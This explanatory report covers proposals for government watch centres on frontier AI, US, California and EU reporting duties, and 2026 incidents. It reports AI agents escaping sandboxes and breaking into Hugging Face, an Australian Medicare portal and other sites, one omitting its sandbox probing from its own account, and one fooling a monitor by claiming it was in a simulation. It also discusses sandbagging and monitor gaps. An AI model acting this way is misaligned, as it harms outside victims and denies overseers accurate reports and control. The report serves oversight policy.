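# Government situational-awareness centres for frontier AI: proposals, existing bodies and evidence from cyber and nuclear watch centres

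## What a situational-awareness centre does and what it would watch

A situational-awareness centre is a government office that collects information about a fast-moving risk, interprets it and warns the people who must act. Governments have long run such offices for missile launches, terrorism, epidemics and cyberattacks. A centre for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would track the few companies that train those models, known as frontier developers, and the chips they use. It would also track what the models can do, what goes wrong with them and other countries' progress in developing them.

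The term "situational awareness" comes from research on pilots and control-room operators. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* describes Mica Endsley's three-level model as the most widely adopted framework. At the first level, perception, a pilot reads altitude and heading. At the second, comprehension, the pilot combines such readings into an account of what is happening. At the third, projection, the pilot estimates what will happen in the near future if nobody intervenes. Each level depends on the ones below it. An air traffic controller who knows the positions of two aircraft must still recognise that their paths cross and estimate when they will do so.

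For an AI centre, perception might mean learning that a company has tripled the number of chips it uses to run unreleased models. Comprehension would mean knowing whether those chips are for a new research programme or an ordinary product launch. Projection would mean estimating what the company's next model could do and when staff would start using it.

Endsley also classified the errors people make at each level. Her list appears in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, a study of 200 cases from a medical reporting system, and is a good guide to how an AI centre could fail. At the level of perception, the data may not exist, or nobody may look at them. At the level of comprehension, people may apply the wrong mental model to accurate data. At the level of projection, they may extend current trends too far. Calls for an AI centre easily become calls for more data,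 which would fix only errors of perception.

### Watching, testing, regulating and responding

Endsley's model of situation awareness ends with projection. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) treats the decision and the action as separate steps that come afterwards. The action then changes the surroundings, so the observer has to look again. The distinction between awareness and action also helps to separate four jobs that governments do around frontier AI. A watch office gathers and interprets reports and signals. A tester runs experiments on a particular model to find out what it can do. A regulator sets rules and can punish companies that break them. A responder acts during an emergency, for instance by helping a victim to shut an intruder out.

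In practice, watching, testing and regulating can overlap. In June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, OpenAI showed the US government the capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models before launch and then, at the government's request, limited the first release to a small group of vetted partners. The government was watching when it learned what the models could do, or testing if officials ran the models themselves. Its request for a narrower release was much closer to regulation, though OpenAI described its compliance as temporary.

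One office can also do several of the jobs on purpose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes and enforces rules for power plants, and it keeps inspectors on site who have real-time access to monitoring data, as Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) both watches and helps to respond: CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* cite a law that obliges civilian federal agencies to notify and consult it about security incidents. The nearest American case in AI is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests frontier models, and in October 2026, as The National Law Review reported, it joined two other agencies in asking developers for voluntary reports of incidents. (The name follows a recent executive order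 which, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, told US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence.)

Combining the jobs is attractive because people who test models know how to interpret a capability score, and a watch office without such people would struggle with comprehension. But developers may be less willing to volunteer embarrassing episodes to an office that can fine them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) concede in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a developer may draw regulatory scrutiny by admitting that its models work with little human oversight, and that confidential channels cannot remove this risk.

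### Why governments see little by default

Frontier developers hold most of the relevant knowledge, and they hold it first, because they use new models inside the company before releasing them and sometimes never release them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal use as a separate stage between research and external deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to released models that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The broader definition matters to a watch office because a model may be public and familiar while researchers inside the company work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request.

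The period of internal use varies a good deal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with strong abilities to find and exploit software flaws, in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) observes that some models may never be released. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger report that half of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but some of the researchers gave a plausible reason, which is that a company that keeps such a model to itself may speed up its own research.

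Internal use is hard to see, Kwon and Casper explain, because a released product generates user complaints, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, whatever the company chooses to disclose. An internal model generates none of this, so outsiders know only what the company tells them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) marks parts of its description of internal systems as speculative for the same reason. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem in which officials need information to know which systems to look into, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

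The claim that internal use sends no outside signals is slightly too strong. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts how, in July 2026, unreleased versions of OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which then had evidence of its own. But a government that relies on victims for such evidence learns about internal models only after they have caused harm.

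Government access before release narrows the gap but does not close it. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. If the framework had applied to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which partners received on 7 April, government access would have begun on 8 March at the earliest, when Anthropic had been using the model for twelve days. The access period would never begin for a model that a company does not release to anyone.

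### Two arguments for monitoring, five years apart

The case for government monitoring of AI is older than these worries about internal use. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, argued that AI kept surprising governments because they gathered information through occasional expert meetings, which were too slow. The paper defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to reveal changes. For example, a single test might show that a facial recognition system works badly on some groups of people, while regular tests would show whether such systems were improving. Regular tests would also show whether tools for attacking computers were advancing faster than tools for defending them.

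Much of the paper concerns products already on the market, and its examples (biased face recognition, deepfakes, recommendation systems) reflect the time when it was written. Its early-warning idea has aged better. For some systems, including language models, using more computing power in development increased the potential for both benefit and harm. A government that knew where large amounts of computing power were in use would therefore know who was likely to build the next powerful system.

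A footnote in the proposal says that governments would look only at what an ordinary customer could see, and would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. This excluded little in 2021, when developers published a large share of their methods, but today it would leave internal use entirely out of view. Whittlestone and Clark did allow that companies might share confidential information about emerging security threats. Their warning about the most likely way to fail still applies: a government could set up a measurement body that never connects to the officials who make decisions, and so produces information nobody asked for. They advised starting with pilot projects, each tied to a named policy need.

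In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they one day decided they had to. He argues that restraint is far easier before a dangerous model exists than after. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few can run it, and nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy of a finished model is gone. Officials who want to keep the option of restraint therefore need to know how close developers are to directly dangerous systems and to systems that could automate AI research.

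Barnett concludes from this that the minimum is mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with legal protection for whistleblowing employees. Further options are third-party audits, staff interviews and resident inspectors on the nuclear model.

Someone who opposes halting AI development can still accept most of that list, since the same information is useful for milder policies. A harder problem is that, according to Barnett, no clear sign marks the point of no return and benchmark results translate poorly into levels of risk. If he is right, a tracking office could have excellent data and still be unable to say when to act. He concludes that governments should act early rather than wait for clearer signals. It seems equally fair to conclude that the office would need to spend as much on interpreting data as on collecting it.

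### Six things to watch

Six subjects cover most of what these writers want governments to know. A government can learn about them through voluntary sharing, legally required reporting, its own tests, intelligence work or whistleblowers, and the best route depends on the subject.

| What to watch | Who holds the data | How a government could get it | How fast it goes stale | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
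| Computing power and large training runs | Chip makers, cloud firms, developers | Legal duty to report large clusters and runs; export records; satellite images and electricity data | Over months for buildings and chips; within a year for any fixed threshold | Better methods get the same model out of fewer chips |
| Measured capabilities | Developers; after release, anyone | Its own tests; legal duty; voluntary sharing of internal scores | Within weeks, as internal versions change | Models reach the top of a test or underperform on purpose; a score is not a level of risk |
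| Automation of AI research | Developers | Confidential reports, voluntary or mandatory; interviews with staff; whistleblowers | Within a few months | Companies count differently, and the share of code that AI writes says little about the pace of research |
| Security of model weights | Developers' security teams; sometimes only the thief | Confidential reports; audits and test attacks; counter-intelligence; whistleblowers | At once, if someone takes a copy | An undetected theft looks the same as no theft |
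| Foreign progress | Foreign developers and governments | Intelligence; tests of released foreign models; published research; exchanges between governments | Over months | Public models understate secret ones; analysts fill gaps with trends |
| Incidents and near-misses | Developers and victims | Legal duty; voluntary reports from developers and victims; whistleblowers | Within hours while an event is under way | More reports may mean better monitoring, not more danger |

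Computing power is the easiest of the six to observe from outside. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres. But it is hard to infer capability from the amount of computing power used. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a training run occupied 60,000 chips for three months, reaching the same capability a year later would take 20,000 chips on the low estimate and 1,000 on the high one. A rule that required developers to report runs of the original size would need a lower threshold by then, but the range is too wide for anyone to say with confidence how much lower.

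Two other developments make the signal less reliable. Developers and smaller groups are working on ways to spread one training run over many separate sites, and a model can become more capable simply by running for longer on each problem, which would not appear in any record of its training. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose what share of their internal computing goes to internally deployed models. A sudden shift in that share may be more informative than the total amount of internal computing.

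Capabilities seem the natural thing to measure directly, and government testers can check a company's claims if they get access to the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report scores on a few public benchmarks of engineering and AI research at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The requirement to report at each major update matters more than the 90-day limit, because Mythos Preview went from internal use to public announcement in 42 days, and a report every 90 days could have missed the whole period. California and New York already require developers to report on risks from internal use, by default every three months.

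The scores are less reliable than they look. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks they recommend may be close to saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. A model may also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. Some behaviour appears only over long tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its checks before internal deployment had missed unwanted behaviour in a model built to work alone for long stretches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*. A government laboratory that had the model for a few weeks could easily miss such behaviour too.

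Automation of AI research deserves separate tracking because it could affect the speed of all other AI developments. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, progress may accelerate, and human reviewers may fall behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks cover mainly software engineering and show little about what happens inside a company. It proposes 14 metrics and identifies four as candidates for confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. These are the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process, the way a company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes on capital. The paper proposes reading the metrics together. If a company hands more high-stakes decisions to AI while reviewers find more defects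 in AI-generated work, that is a much stronger warning than either change alone.

An outside office would need definitions as well as data, as the public figures show. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper cited a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. In June, Transformer reports, Anthropic said its Claude models wrote over 80%. Automation is unlikely to have fallen in between, so the two figures probably count different things, and neither measures how much faster the research went. There is also no agreed level at which such a figure should cause concern. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published metrics of this kind, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) neither has proposed a threshold that would trigger limits. A centre that received these figures would have to set the thresholds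 itself.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights of the leading openly available models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report how many people have each level of access, how the company vets them and what security violations it has recorded. The details would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing a description of the defences would help a malicious insider. Self-reports probably make a company's security look better than it is, even when everyone is honest. Charnock and colleagues mention that a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

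A government gets the least cooperation when it tracks foreign progress, so it must rely on intelligence. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, but satellite images, electricity use and supply-chain paperwork can still reveal a large data centre. Barnett thinks a secret programme would find it hard to recruit leading researchers unnoticed because there are so few of them. He also suggests that the United States and China exchange information about their major data centres and internal capabilities. Analysts can test released foreign models, but these lag behind the models their makers use internally, as released American models do. With so few observations, analysts will be tempted to extrapolate a trend from the last few models, which is the projection error on Endsley's list.

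### Control incidents and near-misses

US agencies had to write new definitions for the last of the six subjects. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent body, published ten voluntary practices with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The practices are for developers whose AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions with software tools) do things during training or testing that nobody told them to do.

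NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. These limits may be explicit or implied, and the event need not affect an outsider to count. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

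OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure describes a control incident and a probable near-miss. In the control incident, researchers told an unreleased model to post its benchmark results only to the company's internal Slack. The model spent over an hour finding weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's rules specified. On another task, the same model tried to reach other systems' private submissions through the back end of the evaluation system. This was a near-miss if the attempt failed and every control held, but an incident if any control failed. The model did not explicitly mention these attempts in its own account of the work, so a report based on that account would have left them out.

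In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem. US law defines a cybersecurity incident mainly by its target, as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks security rules. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But an agent that makes a payment, contacts outsiders or moves machinery without permission may cause a control incident without any cyberattack. The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident also includes imminent danger, which the agencies classify separately for AI as a near-miss.

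The distinction matters for any plan to add AI to the duties of an existing cyber watch office. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may miss unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering two parts for its revised guidance, one for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

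The word "uninstructed" excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them. The agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, so it is not the primary cause of a control incident. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. His firm has a commercial interest in a broader view of the problem, but the objection has some merit for a watch office. When the first report arrives, nobody may know whether an outsider hijacked the agent or the agent departed from its task unprompted. An office that accepted only control incidents would then have to wait for the result of an investigation before opening a case. The definitions also leave the operator to judge what is "significant" and what was "reasonably foreseeable", so two companies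 with identical records could report very different numbers of near-misses.

Developers can learn the facts of an incident quickly. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's monitoring system flagged a model's escape to the live internet within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Under the October practices, developers should meet their existing legal reporting duties and then voluntarily share incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. How soon the government learns of an event that no reporting law covers therefore still depends on the company.

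## The agent incidents of 2026: how long governments took to learn of them

Between July and October 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems or sent them unsolicited material. Most of the agents were in training or under test. The incidents show roughly how much governments could see without a situational-awareness centre. Three of the cases below involved government systems, in Australia, Philadelphia and Washington, and each time the agency learned what had happened from the developer.

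Nobody has an authoritative count of the incidents. A Mitiga co-founder, writing in TechRadar, gives his own count of roughly 30 disclosed accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about half of which reached an outside party. He thinks the real number is probably over 80.

The reporting delay is the time between an event and the moment the government, or the party harmed, hears of it. It consists of a detection delay, before the developer learns what its agent did, and a notification delay, after the developer knows but before it tells anyone. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, similarly separates the "clocks" for an incident's occurrence, detection and reporting. A duty to report can shorten only the notification delay, because a company cannot report what it has not found.

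The table covers the incidents with the best public record. Where only the month of an event is known, the delay is a range.

| Incident | Event | Developer detected it | Victim or government told | Made public | Reporting delay (to detection + to notice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: break-in found late | January | August | By September | September | At least 182 days to detection |
| Anthropic: break-ins at three organisations | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July (two reached) | 30 July | 88–117 days for the earliest (85–114 + 3) |
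| Google: Gemini breach of three companies | May | Not known | Not known | About September | About four months to public confirmation |
| Anthropic: 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Not known | 8 October | 9–10 October | 130–160 days for May; 38–68 for August |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | 83 days (54 + 29) |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim; 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days (8 + 1) |
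| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 81 days (72 + 9) |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before disclosure, by staff accounts | EU regulators, by 7 September | By 7 September | Not known |

### Late detection

Most of the delay in the Philadelphia case was in detection. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website while making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later and told the police nine days after that, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, but slow detection and slow reporting are separate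 failures with different remedies.

Most of these discoveries came from searches of old records prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and by the next day it had found break-ins at three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the Medicare intrusion in August, during a review launched partly in response to the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. Anthropic found most of its October cases by extending its July review to less serious behaviour, according to its post, as quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s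 White House Wants Answers* (2026). Hugging Face's detection of its intruder therefore helped to uncover several unrelated incidents.

Searching old records is slow and misses incidents. Anthropic's first scan overlooked a set of test runs that also had internet access. The company found them in August only because it was assembling records for METR to examine. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic, 2026). The delays in the table make the companies that search hardest look worst, and they probably understate how long incidents stay hidden, because the table omits incidents that nobody has found yet.

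Late detection can let the same fault recur. Anthropic's agents submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 more in August. PJ Media dates the larger batch to August 2025, but HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) and MeriTalk (2026), which cites The New York Times, both put it in 2026. The applications were incomplete and the department processed none of them. Anthropic had stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, but the August batch still went out. HuffPost Greece reports that the company did not cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until October. If someone had noticed the May application and corrected the test, the other 19 might not have been submitted.

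Live monitoring is the obvious remedy, and OpenAI's 15-minute alert in September suggests that it can work. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the break-ins by its own models. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the break-in by Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true.

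### Late notification

OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell the Australian government about an intrusion it had already documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI's agent entered the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September.

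That makes 83 days, at least 29 of them after detection. The commonly quoted figure of 84 days counts from 18 June, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in, so the figure mixes an American date with an Australian one. Albanese made the case public in New York on 23 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

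OpenAI said that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, with no sign of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI had told Hugging Face about a far more damaging attack within about a day of detecting it, so severity may explain some of the difference in reporting time. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI also conceded that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, especially behaviour that does not resemble an ordinary security incident.

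The German wiki case looks worse because the main problem seems to have been disclosure rather than detection. A swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year. As Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters published its story. OpenAI also submitted an incident report to European Union regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). The employees' account gives no exact dates, so the delay in days cannot be calculated from it.

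If a law had required developers to notify victims within three days of detecting an incident, the Medicare delay would have fallen from 83 days to at most 57, and the Philadelphia delay from 81 to 75. Anthropic's delay for the three break-ins it found in July would not have changed, because the company took exactly three days. After the visa case, the White House's AI task force demanded "immediate" disclosure, but that deadline also starts only when the company knows of the incident, so it may reward developers for not looking very hard.

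Faster reports can be less accurate. On 30 July, six days after finding its first three incidents, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, reasoning that its models had believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of this account, concluding that the models had been biased towards reading the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, and had behaved recklessly. Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements, and that its wish to disclose quickly limited the early analysis. An office that receives reports within days should expect some of them to be wrong about the cause, and should ask for a second report later.

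Victims also have reason to want early notice, because the evidence may not last. The Mitiga co-founder points out that organisations typically keep logs for only 90 days. If that period applied here, Services Australia and the Philadelphia police would each have heard about a week before their logs expired, and the State Department would have heard too late to check the application from May.

### The warnings before Hugging Face

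The Hugging Face attack has the shortest delay in the table, yet OpenAI had several chances to prevent it. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected its own data. On 19 July a separate internal alert led OpenAI to start an investigation, which pointed to its own agents a day later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal estimate of roughly ten days from the attack to that confirmation, although OpenAI's dates give nine.

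OpenAI's staff had received earlier signals, according to the company's technical report on the incident. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents using the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The company says that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the agents' communication with one another meant.

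In Endsley's terms this was mainly a failure of comprehension, since the data existed and people had looked at them. At minimum, the compromise of 5 July would probably count as a control incident under the October definition. If OpenAI had reported it within a day, a watch centre would have had five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The centre probably would not have used that time well, since OpenAI's own responders knew much more about the systems and the evaluations still resumed. It would have needed technical staff who could see why the event was serious, and somebody at OpenAI who would listen to them.

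The account of the earlier warnings rests on OpenAI's own investigation, with no outside check. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

### What a watch centre could have found for itself

A government office with no access to developers could still have found useful evidence in a few of these cases. It could have read Hugging Face's announcement four days before OpenAI made the connection, and it might even have identified the source first. Hugging Face's evidence included the address of an OpenAI server, and when the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, they found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. A fusion centre, an office that combines information collected by others, does this kind of matching.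 In the German wiki case, Reuters assembled strong circumstantial evidence from outside the company, and government analysts could in principle have done the same.

One of Anthropic's break-ins also left a public trace. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. By then 15 systems had run it. A centre that followed such removals could have seen the package, but would have had little reason to think it was anything but ordinary malware.

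Governments' own records were of limited use. The Medicare intrusion took place on a government system, so better monitoring of the portal, which Marles's colleagues considered dated, might have detected the break-in, even if it didn't reveal that an AI agent was responsible. Marles described the agent's visits to three other Australian government sites as entirely normal. But according to a timeline Information Age later published, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If the timeline is right, officials may have mistaken that attempt for routine traffic.

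The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their files but did not know about it until Anthropic called, because the site had marked it as spam (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). The State Department likewise held 20 incomplete applications. Ordinary filters had dealt with the immediate problem in Philadelphia, but a bogus form looks much the same whether a prankster or a developer's test produced it, so only the developer's transcripts could show that the submissions were AI incidents. The same was true of Anthropic's July cases, in which the two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. For the Gemini breach, the public dates do not show whether Google was slow to find it or slow to tell the three companies. A government can sometimes detect an incident by running the model itself, as UK AISI, Britain's AI testing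 institute, did with Mythos 5.

A centre could have saved time more reliably after a report arrived. OpenAI sent its Medicare email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where Services Australia's staff found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They began to validate it after the weekend and reported it on 15 September to the Australian Signals Directorate, which leads the country's cyber defence. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Staff at a desk with a contact address that every developer knew could have told all of them the same day.

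## Duties to report to government: the 2023 federal order, California, New York and the EU

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created the first binding American duty to report on frontier models. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). The threshold for models for biological sequence data was lower, at 10^23. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development.

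The order required companies to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and hand over the results of red-team tests, which try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A watch office would have learned much about computing power, capabilities and security from these reports, but nothing about incidents or the automation of AI research. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order did not require companies to run any particular test or to report that a particular capability had appeared. A company therefore had nothing to report about a danger it had not tested for.

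The federal reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about the industrial base. Using it meant the administration did not need a vote in Congress. Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software companies. The duty's dependence on an executive order proved a more serious weakness, because a later president could revoke the order.

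In September 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It would have required companies to declare any qualifying training run or cluster purchase planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule. Federal officials therefore lost their only mandatory source of information about planned training runs, and later state laws did not replace it.

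### How a compute threshold works, and what it misses

Governments would rather regulate by capability than by computing power, but they often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains. The company knows the size of a training run before it starts. A computing-power threshold also spares everyone below it the paperwork.

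There are two common ways to estimate the computing power a run used. The first needs the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of tokens (the word fragments it learned from). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

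6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is 38% of the order's threshold. GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 by Belfield's figure, reached a fifth of it.

The second method starts from the hardware, and suits an official who can count chips but has not seen the model. Take the run of 60,000 chips for three months from the earlier example of falling chip requirements. Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that the run achieves 40% of this in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds:

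60,000 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 operations

The developer would have had to report this run, which is nearly twice the threshold. But Barnett cites estimates that a developer could reach the same capability a year later with 1,000 to 20,000 chips, or 3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 operations, a range entirely below the threshold. A fixed threshold would still cover the leading companies, because they keep increasing their spending, but not the followers who reach last year's frontier with less compute. Belfield says governments meant to raise the threshold over time so that it applied to only a few systems. If the concern is what a model can do, there is an equally good argument for lowering it.

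A threshold on training compute misses the capability that models gain from longer running times and that small models gain by imitating large ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends that lawmakers provide a way to replace the metric as well as update the number. That seems right. Training compute is a reasonable basis for deciding which companies should report, but a poor one for deciding what they should report.

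### California's two channels

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026). Large developers, with annual revenues above $500 million, must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

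The definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower than the name suggests. It has four categories:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit such deception.

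A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The July attack, in which hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, was the first serious test of this wording. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the first three categories did not apply. It thought the breach might meet some elements of the fourth, but was much less sure that it met all of them. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of the state's law on frontier AI incidents, Mission Local reported. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, said the governor had been wrong to veto an earlier and broader bill.

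The other incidents of 2026 would not have qualified either, as far as the public record shows. Nobody died when an agent entered the Medicare portal or sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category might cover some behaviour inside the companies, but the developer decides whether the increase in risk was "material".

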